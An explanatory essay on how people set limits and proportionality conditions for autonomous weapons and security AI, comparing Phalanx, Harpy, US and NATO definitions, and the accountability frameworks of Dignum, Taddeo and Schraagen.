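# Bounded autonomy for AI systems in security settings: how limits and proportionality conditions are specified

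## What it means for a machine to act within limits

Armed forces and security agencies use some machines that act without a person approving each step. People set limits on these machines, such as a permitted area or class of target. A common defence of this practice is that such a machine is acceptable when people have decided beforehand what it may act on, where and for how long, and how much harm it may cause to others. Security settings include war, policing and the defence of computer networks, but most of the definitions and debate concern weapons, so weapons are the easiest place to start.

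### A gun and a loitering munition

Phalanx is a rapid-fire gun with its own radar, mounted on warships. The US Navy describes it as an inner layer of defence against anti-ship missiles and aircraft that have got through a fleet's other defences. Goalkeeper, a Dutch gun, does the same job. A missile that close gives the crew only seconds to respond, so nobody aims the gun by hand. The crew switches it on and sets minimum and maximum values for features such as an object's speed and angle of approach. The gun then searches the sky by itself, tracks whatever falls inside those values and fires at it. Phalanx also checks automatically whether it has destroyed the object.

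In *Bounded Autonomy*, the human-factors researcher Jan Maarten Schraagen uses both guns as a test case. He adds that people watch the gun while it runs and can physically disable it if it stops responding to their commands. He also notes that the gun will destroy a friendly aircraft that matches the settings. Speed and angle describe how an object is moving but not who sent it. A set of sensor features like these, which a system treats as marking a permitted target, is called a target profile, and it can be quite a crude description of the intended target.

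Harpy also works to a profile, but in a very different way. It is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds something matching its profile, then dives into it. It targets radars, which it finds by detecting their radio signals. IAI (2025), the Israeli manufacturer, advertises it as "fully autonomous" and as a fire-and-forget weapon. According to Defense Update's trade-press article *Harpy Air Defense Suppression System*, it patrols the area its users assign and attacks any hostile radar that comes on in its vicinity. The users need not know where the radar is when they launch, which IAI's product page presents as a selling point.

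People set limits on both weapons, but Harpy's limits leave much more open. A crew that switches on Phalanx knows roughly what the gun will shoot at (something coming in fast), where (next to their own ship) and when (while they have it on). A crew that launches Harpy knows the kind of target (a radar) and the general area. The exact target and time depend on which radar the enemy turns on and when, and the crew may not know what is beside the antenna at that moment.

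### What counts as autonomous

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage (attack) targets without further action by an operator. Writers on the subject often quote this definition. The 2012 version had "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023), an advocacy organisation critical of these weapons, pointed out that the new text drops "human" but defines an operator as a person, which leaves the meaning about the same.

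Whether a weapon system counts as autonomous depends on what "select" means. The US Department of Defense defines target selection as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. An officer who sends Harpy against "enemy radars" has therefore chosen only a class of object, and it is the weapon that selects the target in the directive's sense. Phalanx is also an autonomous weapon system, because its crew choose a band of speeds and angles and never a particular missile.

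The directive's other main category is the semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. The US Department of Defense counts some fire-and-forget missiles as semi-autonomous, provided the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that only the selected targets will be in view when the missile's seeker switches on. IAI also calls Harpy fire and forget, but a crew that launches it without knowing where any radar is cannot meet that condition.

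What separates the two weapons under the directive is supervision. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is one whose design lets operators step in and end an engagement before damage reaches an unacceptable level. Phalanx, with its crew watching, belongs in that subclass; a fire-and-forget Harpy does not. (The difference also affects which weapons need approval from senior officials.)

NATO's official glossary, *AAP-06(2019)* (2019), defines autonomy, which the US directive does not. Under the NATO definition, a system has autonomy if it can work towards desired goals "within parameters established by programming and without outside intervention", drawing on "acquired knowledge and an evolving situational awareness". Situational awareness is the military term for an ongoing understanding of what is happening around one. Limits are therefore part of the definition, and a system that acted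 outside its programmed parameters would not be showing autonomy in this sense.

Whether the two weapons count as autonomous under NATO's wording depends partly on how strictly one reads the phrase about knowledge. Schraagen considers this question for the guns. At first sight they don't qualify, since a gun that compares speeds with preset values has acquired no knowledge and has little awareness of anything. But they do qualify if pre-programmed specifications count as acquired knowledge and a constantly updated model of the target's features counts as situational awareness. The same reasoning applies to Harpy, whose knowledge of radars is also loaded by people. Harpy easily meets the other condition, "without outside intervention", while Phalanx meets it only if a crew that could intervene but doesn't counts as not intervening. So although both weapons are plainly autonomous by the US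 test, NATO's wording could include both, exclude both, or include only Harpy.

The disagreement extends beyond these two bodies. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022) collected twelve definitions from states and international organisations in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*. The Dutch definition, from 2017, covers weapons whose attack nobody can stop after launch, which would seem to include Harpy but not a gun with an off switch. In the same year, Norway declined to call existing weapons "fully autonomous" if they are highly automatic but work within very tight limits of space and time. On that view, a tight enough limit takes a weapon out of the category. France described fully autonomous lethal weapons as systems that did not yet exist. China listed among their basic characteristics that nobody can terminate them once they start and that they kill regardless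 of conditions and targets.

Taddeo and Blanchard argue that a government with a demanding enough definition of autonomous weapons can declare itself against them while still building machines that select and attack targets by themselves. They repeat a similar complaint by the campaign group Article 36 against the United Kingdom. Schraagen writes that demanding definitions make the weapons now in service merely "highly automated", although their effects are "just as lethal". For anyone studying limits, this is a good reason to prefer the US wording, which at least covers weapons whose limits can be examined. But in July 2026 the summary of Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, still described the lack of any agreed meaning for "autonomous weapons" as a critical gap.

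### Why autonomy does not require AI

A weapon can select its own targets without artificial intelligence. Engineers developed Phalanx and Goalkeeper in the 1970s using what Schraagen calls linear programming methods and no AI, yet both fully meet the US definition of an autonomous weapon. According to Schraagen, this is because the definition concerns a function, selecting and engaging targets, and AI is only one technology for performing it. Better AI might let a gun tell friend from foe, but it would not change how much the gun needs its crew's help.

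In the official texts too, an autonomous system need not use AI. The US Department of Defense attaches extra requirements to "systems incorporating AI capabilities", which implies that some autonomous weapons lack them. NATO's definition of autonomy refers to programming and does not mention AI, although Schraagen thinks the terms "knowledge" and "awareness" hint at it. The public summary of NATO's plan for autonomous systems also refers to "AI-enabled autonomous systems" as one type among others.

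Taddeo and Blanchard nonetheless think that definitions should mention the ability to adapt, because adaptation introduces unpredictability. Their definition covers a machine that can change its internal states to pursue a goal without another agent's direct intervention, and that *may* also be able to change the rules by which it does so. Schraagen takes this to require a learning system, and concludes that the definition excludes the ship's guns and describes something no commander would accept. That looks like a misreading, because Taddeo and Blanchard state that a rule-based system can qualify. Their example of an autonomous weapon without adaptive abilities is a sensor that detects an incoming object and triggers fire to destroy it, which is a fair description of Phalanx.

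### In, on and off the loop

Another vocabulary classifies weapons by a person's role in the "loop", the cycle in which a system senses something, chooses a response and acts. People are in the loop when they take part in each decision, on the loop when the system runs by itself but they can override it, and off the loop (some authors write "out of") when they can do neither after launch. A missile crew that picks each target is in the loop. A crew watching Phalanx is on the loop, though it may have little chance to override the system when a missile is seconds away. A crew that has launched a fire-and-forget Harpy is off the loop.

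Weapons with the same task can give the operator different roles. Janes, a defence publisher, reported on the Mini Harpy, a later and smaller weapon that also hunts radars. According to IAI, its operators stay in control up to the last moment and can stop the attack at any stage. Janes describes its camera guidance as "man-in-the-loop". Strictly, an operator who can halt an attack that otherwise goes ahead by itself is on the loop, but the terms are often used loosely.

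An override button does not make a weapon any less autonomous under the US definition. Taddeo and Blanchard defend this view by arguing that automation makes human intervention unnecessary, but not necessarily impossible, so a machine can operate independently and still be under some form of human control. They criticise the French definition for failing to make this distinction. An article in War on the Rocks argued that calling a machine autonomous is meaningless without specifying which function it performs by itself. For example, Phalanx aims and fires by itself but goes wherever the ship's captain takes it, while Harpy also flies itself.

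### Three questions about limits

In war, limits on a machine have to help people comply with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. Three of its rules come up repeatedly. Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military advantage anticipated, and the exact legal wording of this rule causes much of the difficulty. Precautions are the feasible steps that attackers must take to check their targets and spare civilians, including calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Taddeo and Blanchard report a consensus that armed forces may use autonomous weapons only in compliance with this law. The disagreement is over whether compliance is possible with these weapons.

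Much of that disagreement is confused because people argue about three questions at once: what the limits are, whether the machine stays within them, and whether staying within them is enough to make its use acceptable.

One can often learn a weapon's limits from its settings and orders, without any test firing. For Phalanx, the limits include a range of speeds and angles; for Harpy, they are an area and a profile of radar signals. Neither target profile contains a figure for nearby civilians, so if anyone has weighed civilian harm, a person did it before switching the weapon on.

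Keeping the machine within its limits is an engineering problem. The US Department of Defense lists many causes of failure, including coding errors, jamming, decoys and enemy cyber-attacks, any of which might send a munition outside its area or cause it to mistake another signal for a radar. The department's directive calls for testing under such conditions. It also calls for a system to break off an engagement, or refer back to its operator, if it cannot complete the engagement within the time and area its users intended. Assurance is harder for a machine that keeps learning in use, because it gradually changes from the version that people tested.

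A weapon can pass every such test and still do terrible harm. If a ship's gun shoots down a friendly aircraft that matched its settings, the gun has not malfunctioned or broken any limit. The US Department of Defense would call this an "unintended engagement", its term for force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to target. Harpy could hit the kind of radar its users intended and also kill a family living next to it. The US Navy has adapted Phalanx for use on land against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds, according to NAVSEA, its command responsible for ships and their weapons. Settings that are reasonable over open sea may be reckless beside a town or under an airport's approach path, even if the gun keeps to them in both places.

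Some critics would object to letting a machine decide to kill a person even if it never hit the wrong target. As Taddeo and Blanchard summarise the argument, this violates the person's dignity, however sophisticated the machine. The objection is weakest against a gun that fires at missiles and strongest against a weapon that targets people. Tighter limits on area or time do not resolve the objection, although a limit that ruled out human targets might.

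The same three questions arise away from the battlefield, where much of the vocabulary above does not apply. Directive 3000.09 excludes cyberspace capabilities, for instance, and police officers who use force are subject to different law from soldiers in combat. Suppose a network's defenders install a program that disconnects any computer showing signs of intrusion, and give it a list of the machines it may disconnect. The questions are then what is on the list, whether the program ever disconnects a machine that is not on it, and, if the network belongs to a hospital, what happens to the patients when the program disconnects a machine that is.

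## Responsible autonomy: building values and accountability into the system

In *Responsible Autonomy*, the computer scientist Virginia Dignum (2017) argues that designers should build moral and social values into any system that makes decisions, in a form that other people can inspect. A hospital's network defenders could use this approach to decide whether their program may disconnect computers on the wards, and to explain that decision to patients, as they may later have to. Dignum's examples include self-driving cars and care robots. She does not discuss weapons, but other researchers have since written comparable principles for armed forces.

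### Accountability, responsibility and transparency

Dignum starts from three principles. Accountability means that people can derive a decision from the algorithms and data behind it, including any values and norms the designers represented in them. Responsibility means a clear chain from the decision to the user, owner, manufacturer, developer and anyone else who contributed to it. Transparency means that people can inspect the algorithms and data and find out where the data came from.

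If the program cuts off a ward computer, an investigator should be able to determine which signs of intrusion triggered which rule (accountability). She should also be able to find out who put that computer on the list, who supplied the program and who switched it on (responsibility). Both require the supplier to let her inspect the program (transparency).

Later in the paper, Dignum redefines two of these terms. She defines accountability in terms of answerability, blame and liability, and responsibility as "being in charge" or being the cause of a success or failure. A machine can be a cause, so her definition of responsibility allows her to call a machine responsible, as she later does.

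### From a value to a testable requirement

To get from a value to working software, Dignum borrows the value hierarchy from the philosopher Ibo van de Poel. The hierarchy has values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. Each requirement exists for the sake of a norm, and each norm for the sake of a value. In a given context, meeting the requirement *counts as* following the norm, and following the norm counts as respecting the value. Writing this down is meant to expose decisions that would otherwise stay hidden in the code.

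As an invented example, take an air force that is buying a radar-hunting loitering munition and starts from the value "protect civilians".

The designers might choose a norm against attacking a radar if the blast is likely to injure civilians. That is a substantial choice, because the norm is stricter than the legal rule of proportionality. Another team might adopt the legal rule, which would require a way to weigh harm against military advantage. The designers' norm also covers only injuries from the blast, so it ignores the effect on a clinic that shares a generator with the radar.

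The next step is a requirement that the munition abandon its dive if the radar is within 300 metres of any building on a protected list, which must be less than 24 hours old at launch. Engineers can test this by placing transmitters at measured distances from listed buildings, on a range or in simulation, and counting how often the munition abandons its dive.

Setting the distance at 300 metres requires somebody to decide what risk of injury is acceptable at the edge of the circle. Engineers can estimate how far fragments fly and how accurately the munition locates a transmitter, but they cannot calculate the acceptable risk. Accepting a risk of one in a hundred gives a shorter distance than accepting one in ten thousand. Somebody also has to decide which buildings go on the list and how many failures in testing are too many.

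The hardest judgement in moving back up the hierarchy is whether meeting the requirement counts as protecting civilians. It reasonably could over a desert with a few well-mapped buildings, but not in a town where families have moved into unlisted barns and warehouses, because a munition that had passed every test might kill them. The hierarchy doesn't prevent this, but it leaves a record from which an inquiry can find out who chose 300 metres and why.

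### Four ways of making the decision

Dignum also considers who should decide when a system runs into a moral choice, and describes four arrangements.

Under human control, a person decides. This covers both an autopilot that a person supervises and what she calls a "guardian angel", a system that supervises the person. The designers' main task is to make sure the person knows enough about the situation when they intervene.

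Regulation means designing the environment so that the machine never has to make a moral choice. Her example is a smart highway, where the road infrastructure controls the vehicles. People do the moral reasoning in advance, and institutions monitor the result. Limits fixed before use are closest to this approach. For example, a navy that closes the airspace around a ship before switching on Phalanx deals with the risk to airliners in advance instead of leaving it to the gun.

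An artificial moral agent is a system that evaluates the moral consequences of its options and can explain its choice in moral terms. The last arrangement is random choice, based on the idea that when both options are wrong, it may be better not to choose deliberately.

| Who or what decides | Accountable | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| A person (human control) | The user | The user |
| The regulated environment | Institutions | Institutions |
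| An artificial moral agent | The system, if it can explain itself | The system |
| Chance | Nobody | Nobody |

Dignum describes the artificial moral agent inconsistently. In her summary, she calls the system accountable because it explains and responsible because it deliberates, but in her discussion she calls the algorithmic approach "not accountable but responsible". The two passages are compatible if the second concerns a learning system that cannot explain its decision but can still be identified as the cause. She contrasts this with company bosses who have claimed to be answerable for business decisions but not responsible for fraud.

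Weapons mix these arrangements. The crew of a ship's gun sets the gun's limits beforehand and then watches it operate, which combines regulation with human control. After a crew launches a fire-and-forget Harpy, everything depends on what people decided beforehand.

### One dilemma, several answers

Dignum uses the trolley problem to show what an artificial moral agent would involve. A runaway trolley is heading for five people who cannot move, and an observer can pull a lever that diverts it towards one person instead. She uses it to represent any choice between bad options, such as a rescue robot deciding which victim to reach first.

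A consequentialist machine, which judges actions by their results, pulls the lever to save the larger number. A machine that follows a human-rights approach does not pull it, because nobody may make decisions about other people's lives. A deontological machine judges the action against rules such as traffic law and perhaps human-rights law. A virtue-based machine does nothing, on the grounds that a virtuous person would not deliberately do harm. Dignum gives each theory only a sentence or so, and many virtue ethicists would dispute the last conclusion.

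A system's decision also depends on how it ranks values. A self-driving car that ranks pleasure highly will tend to protect its passenger, while one that ranks benevolence highly may protect pedestrians. The order in which a machine applies its rules can also change what it does.

Each theory also creates its own programming problem. The consequences of an action go on indefinitely, so a consequentialist machine needs a cut-off point. A deontological machine must represent how its possible actions relate to the rules. A virtue-based machine would have to reason about its own motives, and Dignum adds that it would need a way to deal with regret. She doubts that any computer, or any human, could gather all the relevant information in time.

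Designers of such a machine would therefore have to choose its theory, its ranking of values and its cut-off before anyone switched it on. They would largely be making its moral choices in advance, with less knowledge of the circumstances.

Dignum cites an experiment by Bertram Malle and colleagues in which people expected robots to act, and blamed them less for acting than for failing to act. But she warns designers against treating popular opinion as morality, and compares doing so to a Roman emperor following the crowd's wishes at the circus.

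### A version for defence

*Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence in National Defence* (Taddeo, McNeish and colleagues, 2021) proposes five principles. They concern the justification for using AI, the fairness and transparency of the systems, human moral responsibility, human control over the systems, and reliability. The UK Ministry of Defence funded the work, and two of the four authors worked at the ministry's laboratory.

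The principles do not yet cover weapons. Taddeo and colleagues divide military AI by purpose into support work such as logistics, hostile action without physical force such as cyber operations, and "kinetic" action, which uses physical force. They wrote the principles for the first two and left the third for later work. The hospital's disconnection program is the kind of system they had in mind. They mention products already on sale that restrict a security program to a "playbook" of predetermined responses, which is a limit in the sense used here.

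Under the first principle, people must justify giving a task to AI and be able to reverse that decision if it turns out badly. Attackers in cyberspace must also respect proportionality, though Taddeo and colleagues concede that it is difficult to weigh damage to data or services against a military aim. For transparency, they recommend ethical audits and independent scrutiny of suppliers, even where the findings must stay secret. For reliability, they want AI systems monitored throughout their use, because slight changes in inputs can make a system perform much worse.

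They are clearer than Dignum about responsibility. An AI system can do things that are morally good or bad, but only humans are morally responsible for the outcome. They offer two ways to identify the responsible humans. The linear way follows the chain of command, so the commander who authorised the hospital's program takes responsibility for its failures, provided the commander had proper training and adequate information about how it might fail.

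The radial way of assigning responsibility is for harms that nobody intended and no single person caused. For example, a supplier might change a detection rule, a contractor might rename some computers and a commander might approve the program, all acting reasonably, and together they might cut off an intensive care ward. Everyone in the network is then fully responsible regardless of fault, as under strict liability in law. Taddeo and colleagues intend this to make everyone more careful, not to distribute punishment. It is harder to accept as a judgement of blame, since the contractor may not have known that the names mattered.

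The control principle requires at least a person on the loop who understands the system and can unplug it in time. Taddeo and colleagues therefore write that it "does not admit fire and forget uses of AI". If extended to weapons, the principle would exclude a fire-and-forget munition that relied on AI, however carefully its users had chosen the area and the target profile. Dignum, by contrast, allows people to settle the moral questions in advance and leave the machine to run.

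### Three reconnaissance scenarios

In *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), the military sensor maker HENSOLDT and the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB try to apply such principles to particular systems. Their engineers settled on traceability, proportionality, governability (the power to override a system or shut it down), responsibility and reliability.

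They describe proportionality as cutting across the other principles, and find it in four of Taddeo and colleagues' five principles, all except reliability. They use the word more broadly than the law does. In their sense, a system's output must fit humanitarian law, a legitimate military objective and the rules of engagement, which are a military's orders about when it may use force. Someone must also weigh the threat against the risks of the proposed response.

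The first scenario takes place on a submarine. Software classifies the vessels in the periscope image but cannot determine whether one is civilian or military. In the engineers' demonstration on a photograph of a whaling boat, the model assigned 28 percent to "training ship", which the engineers treat as a civilian class, and 20 percent to "patrol boat". A heatmap shows that the front of the boat produced the military score. The officer zooms in, recognises a whaling harpoon and orders the submarine to dive to avoid a collision.

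In the second scenario, an airborne sensor watches the surroundings of a military camp. The software reports a group of people approaching but cannot determine whether they are playing or running. Cameras show that they are children, and the system recommends asking the local police to lead them away. Meanwhile, a truck carrying armed people turns towards the camp, and the system recommends a stronger response. An officer decides in both cases, and the software logs each click.

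The third scenario is set in a city, where an operator exchanges messages with an AI assistant. An enemy armoured vehicle has stopped near a school, so the assistant reports that the vehicle is not an eligible target. The assistant also predicts that a hostile convoy will cross an area where an attack would not harm civilians. When the convoy gets there, the operator checks it and approves it as a target.

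These scenarios show how principles might shape what appears on a screen, but proportionality in the legal sense hardly features in them. The submarine officer's check distinguishes a fishing boat from a warship, which is a matter of distinction, although the engineers claim that it "guarantees the proportionality". In the city, a fixed rule about schools replaces any weighing of harm against advantage, and the convoy becomes a target only once no civilian harm is likely. Nobody in the three scenarios has to decide how many civilian deaths would be excessive. When a principle cuts across all the others, a system can easily end up with no part assigned to apply it.

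The city scenario also ends in the approval of a target, a step towards the kinetic uses that Taddeo and colleagues set aside. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB acknowledge that gap and say they apply the principles only to decision support. They report no trials with operators. An officer with three alarms to handle and thirty seconds to decide may click "confirm" without noticing any harpoon, and the log would look the same as if the officer had noticed one.

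### Are the principles too general?

Critics complain that nobody can use principles like these to pass or fail an actual system. Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024), in *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, quote one critic who calls AI ethics principles "meaningless" and "toothless". They also cite a study in which software engineering students and professional developers gave much the same answers to ethical questions whether or not they had seen a code of ethics. According to *Responsible (use of) AI*, the US Department of Defense's five AI principles are useful goals but hard to apply to a specific technology.

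Official guidance has not fully solved the problem. A US defence unit's checklist includes the question "have you clearly defined tasks?", but Blanchard and colleagues object that the checklist gives no criteria for a good answer. The developer or operator who fills it in then has to make the ethical judgements, perhaps without any training in ethics.

In *From AI Ethics Principles to Practices*, Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas (2024) compare AI ethics principles to a constitution, because both need interpreters. They propose an independent ethics board that would divide a system's life into stages, from design to use, and work out what each principle requires at each stage. The board would then set criteria for balancing principles that conflict, as when openness about a system would help an enemy defeat it.

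This is a good answer to the charge of uselessness, and a board could well produce requirements like the 300-metre rule. It won't satisfy people who want a pass mark that involves no judgement, because two competent boards might choose different distances. Taddeo and colleagues warned in 2021 that nobody should follow their principles "as an algorithm".

### Are the people at risk consulted?

Dignum wants designers to use a participatory process to draw out the values of "designers and stakeholders". In security work, the people with the most at stake may live in another country, where a foreign munition could hit them.

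The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2021) record that the ministry spent more than a year consulting over 120 people on its principles, drawn from more than 80 organisations in defence, academia, industry and civil society. The list does not include civilians in places where British forces might fight as a category. Representation is also uneven between states, and Project Ploughshares (2025), a Canadian peace research organisation, argues that a more global process would give more countries a stake in the norms for military AI.

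Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas would give civil-society representatives seats on their board to speak for noncombatants, alongside organisations such as the International Committee of the Red Cross. Members would have to argue towards rules whose effects every party could accept as fair. This is probably the best anyone can do before a war, when nobody knows which towns the fighting will reach, but the representatives will not be in those towns themselves.

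Blanchard and colleagues point out that meaningful participation becomes harder as the group grows, and that secrecy may stop members from learning enough about a weapon to judge it. A board's agreement on 300 metres would also not settle whether that distance is right, if Dignum is correct that what people accept can differ from what is morally acceptable.

### Can a machine be the responsible party?

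Dignum's 2017 paper concludes that AI systems are artefacts "fully under the control and responsibility of their owners or users". But she also makes the artificial moral agent responsible "by deliberation" and mentions work on the possible legal personhood of autonomous systems. This leaves the paper open to the objection that a machine cannot apologise, pay compensation or go to prison, which is why many people find it absurd to call one responsible.

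She is firmer in ITU's *Bringing A.R.T. to A.I*, an undated article that the UN's telecommunications agency republished before a summit in May 2018. She writes there that "we are the ones responsible for" AI systems, and that a self-driving car that harms a pedestrian is not accountable, because it is an artefact. The article may be no later than the paper, so she may not have changed her mind. In the same article, she still describes responsibility as partly the capability of AI systems to answer for their decisions.

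The best defence of her is that she uses "responsible" in two senses. A munition can be responsible for a death in the sense of causing it, as a faulty brake can, but only people can be responsible in the sense of deserving blame and owing an explanation, as Taddeo and colleagues state outright. The objection is right about her wording but does little to weaken her proposal, because her chain of responsibility runs from the decision to the user, owner and developer, who are people or organisations. It would be clearer not to call machines "responsible" at all. Whether someone in that chain can always be fairly blamed is a separate problem, known as the responsibility gap.

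### Should anyone build artificial moral agents?

Some critics would remove artificial moral agents from Dignum's list altogether. The philosophers Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins put the burden of proof on those who want to build them. According to Czyszczoń (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson fears that treating machines as agents shifts blame from designers to the supposed autonomy of an algorithm. Bryson sees an AI system as a tool like a car, however complicated it gets. *Responsible (use of) AI* similarly warns against expecting ethical reasoning from AI, though it does not oppose further research on the subject.

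There are also technical doubts. According to Czyszczoń, the prototypes need a complete moral description of the world, which nobody has managed to write. The number of possibilities to compare grows exponentially with the number of people and outcomes involved, so a machine with only milliseconds to decide must take shortcuts and may miss the least harmful option.

Most machines seem not to need moral reasoning. A cash machine that will not pay out more than the balance prevents a wrong without any concept of theft, and collision-avoidance equipment in aircraft does something similar. Czyszczoń thinks that most current AI applications also have their ethics built in as safety constraints. That supports the case for limits set by people.

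Dignum can reply that she never required artificial moral agents. They are one of four options, and under regulation a machine needs little moral reasoning. She also responds to Bryson's position, arguing that the chain of responsibility is getting longer as systems adapt to surroundings that nobody fully predicted.

That reply is more persuasive for roads than for war. A highway authority can control the whole road, whereas an enemy can park a radar beside a school because the munition's designers did not expect it. Defenders of artificial moral agents can say that only a machine able to weigh the situation would cope, but nobody can check that it weighs a school against a radar properly unless someone can say in advance how it should. Without that standard, the safer choice is to keep a person in the decision or not to launch.

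## Bounded autonomy: the claim that machine independence is always limited by people

Schraagen argues that no machine acts quite independently of the people who built it, as an artificial moral agent would have to. People program every autonomous system, choose its task and decide when to switch it on, so in his view there is only "bounded autonomy", not machine autonomy as such. He offers the idea partly to get around the dispute over how to define autonomous weapons. The demanding definitions cover no existing weapon, while the US definition separates autonomous weapons from ordinary guided missiles in a way he finds superficial.

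### Simon's idea and Kaber's requirements

Schraagen modelled the term on "bounded rationality", a concept from the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon. Economists often described a rational person as someone who has a fixed list of options, knows how probable each outcome is, and picks the option with the highest expected utility (the value of its outcomes, weighted by their probability). Simon objected that nobody can do this for a sizeable problem, because human memory and attention are too limited. Instead, people build a simplified model of their situation and act sensibly within it. They think up options as they go, estimate the odds, and settle for an option that is good enough, which Simon called satisficing. For example, someone looking for a house might view a dozen and choose one that meets their needs.

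To make the same move for machines, Schraagen needs an ideal to relax, and he takes it from the human-factors researcher David Kaber. In 2018 Kaber set three requirements for an autonomous agent:

- Viability: the agent can keep up its basic functions in a given environment.
- Independence: it performs its function without help from other agents.
- Self-governance: it is free to define its own goals and work out a strategy, which takes an ability to learn and plan.

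Kaber treats autonomy as all or nothing. He considers an agent without self-governance automated, and calls the term "semi-autonomous" a misnomer. Phalanx fails his test because it neither learns nor chooses its mission, even though its designers hardened it for use at sea and it can work there without help. According to Schraagen, Kaber found no autonomous systems outside known and static environments.

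Schraagen relaxes each requirement. A boundedly autonomous system need only maintain a limited set of functions, and for a shorter time. It may depend on parameters that people set while planning the attack. It need not set its own goals, but it must work towards the mission's goals, using knowledge from controlled training sessions and a continuously updated model of its surroundings. Phalanx and Harpy can both meet these looser requirements if preset data again count as knowledge.

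His general description of bounded autonomy follows Simon's wording closely. A system's capacity for viability, independence and self-governance is "very limited" compared with the variety of real-world environments it would have to adapt to. The system therefore relies on a simplified model, and is autonomous only with respect to that model. For example, he writes that a human driver knows what pigeons on the road will do, but a self-driving car slams on its brakes and the driver behind runs into it.

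He applies this to weapons in what he calls a maxim: a weapon's capacity to select and engage targets by itself depends heavily on parameters people set during targeting and on legal, ethical and societal constraints.

### Mission autonomy and platform autonomy

The maxim divides labour between people and machines. Schraagen assigns mission autonomy, which is deciding what a system should do and within which constraints, to people. They include the hundreds who may take part in planning an attack, and those who designed the weapon, tested it and trained its users. Platform autonomy is what the machine does by itself after activation.

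In the typical sequence he describes, a commander orders a task, software may help draw up a plan, the commander adjusts or approves it, and the plan goes to the drone or robot with its conditions and constraints.

Schraagen's terms can be confusing. In his usage, people exercise "mission autonomy", but he also writes that loitering munitions can engage more kinds of target because of "their mission autonomy". That makes sense only if he means the mission people have given them. He also uses "platform" broadly, for anything from a drone to a ship's gun or a missile, whereas Horowitz, in an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, treats munitions, platforms and operational systems as three separate categories of autonomous weapon.

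The division works out as follows for three familiar weapons.

| Weapon | What people decide (mission autonomy) | What the machine does (platform autonomy) |
|---|---|---|
| Guided missile | Which target to hit, and when to fire | Steers itself onto that target |
| Close-in gun | The range of speeds and angles, and when the gun is on | Finds, tracks and fires at anything within the range |
| Loitering munition | The class of target, the search area and the launch time | Searches, picks an object that fits its profile and dives into it |

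In every row, people set limits and a machine acts within them. Schraagen concludes that the three weapons differ only in degree. People usually program a guided missile to attack a single target, and they have relaxed that constraint "somewhat" for the gun and the loitering munition. Caton also argues, in a paper for the US Army's Strategic Studies Institute, that autonomy is a function that varies and not a discrete property of a system.

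This view has the practical advantage of directing attention to decisions made before launch. Schraagen compares the usual focus on the moment of attack to blaming a nurse for a medication error that was the fault of the hospital's organisation. If a loitering munition hits a clinic, an inquiry on his model would focus on who drew the search area, who wrote the target profile and what the testers tried, and would focus less on the last few seconds of the flight.

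Schraagen's division is less clear when software helps write the plan. If a program proposes the target, the area and the timing, and a tired officer approves all three in a minute, people have formally exercised mission autonomy, but the program has largely determined the plan. Schraagen does not discuss this case.

### A chosen target or any member of a class

In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a paper for the think tank Center for a New American Security, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) see a difference in kind between a missile and a loitering munition. They define a weapon as autonomous if its users intend it to engage targets that no human has specifically decided to engage. They suggest that "self-targeted" and "human-targeted" might be clearer than "autonomous" and "semi-autonomous".

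Their most useful comparison is between two weapons that attack radars. HARM, an American missile, has a range of about 90 kilometres and flies at over 1,200 kilometres an hour, so it is in the air for roughly four and a half minutes. A pilot has to fire it at a particular radar because it has no time to search for one. Harpy can travel 500 kilometres at no more than 185 kilometres an hour, so it can stay in the air for at least 2.7 hours, about 36 times as long, and its users can send it to search for a radar.

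Scharre and Horowitz concede that a loitering munition's sensor may be no more sophisticated than a guided missile's. The two weapons differ in how long they fly and how much ground they cover, so the people launching them have to know different things.

Schraagen answers that "target selection" has two meanings. It can mean picking out an object to attack after the weapon is activated, or it can mean writing the target parameters into the software, which people do much earlier. In the second sense, people select Harpy's targets as well as HARM's. He criticizes Scharre and Horowitz for not mentioning this. They had remarked that if homing missiles counted as autonomous, the debate would be "a lot of fuss for nothing", and Schraagen suggests that this description fits the debate as far as definitions go.

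The complaint is unfair, because Scharre and Horowitz do say that loitering munitions follow "pre-programmed rules". Scharre and Sayler (2016) say more explicitly that humans would program and launch an autonomous weapon, which would then be free to select its own targets over a wide area. So both sides agree that people write the parameters, but disagree about how much this limits the machine's independence.

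Schraagen is right that the hardware has no sharp dividing line. A crew that sent a Harpy to an area small enough to contain only one known radar would have chosen the target. The crew's tactics keep some fire-and-forget missiles on their chosen targets, so a careless pilot could use one much more like a loitering munition.

But a difference in degree can be large enough to change what people are able to judge. A pilot firing a HARM can consider what stands next to one antenna, while a crew launching a Harpy would have to consider every place in the search area where a radar might come on during the next few hours. Anyone estimating civilian harm needs that information, and writing a target profile does not provide it. It therefore makes sense to keep Scharre and Horowitz's distinction but apply it to each use of a weapon as well as to its type, because launching a Harpy at one known radar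 is a very different decision from launching it at whatever radar turns up.

### Weapons that change their own rules

Taddeo and Blanchard instead define an autonomous weapon by its internal workings. It must be able to change its internal states, and it may also be able to change the "transition rules" that govern how it moves from one state to the next. An internal state is the machine's configuration at a given moment, such as the values in a neural network. A munition that switches from searching to diving when it detects a radar has changed its state. If it revised, in flight, its criteria for what counts as a radar, it would have changed its rules.

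Schraagen likens this to Kaber's self-governance. He thinks commanders would reject a self-governing weapon because they could not predict its actions and it might break their rules of engagement. He also claims that people would have no control over it, although the definition allows for control.

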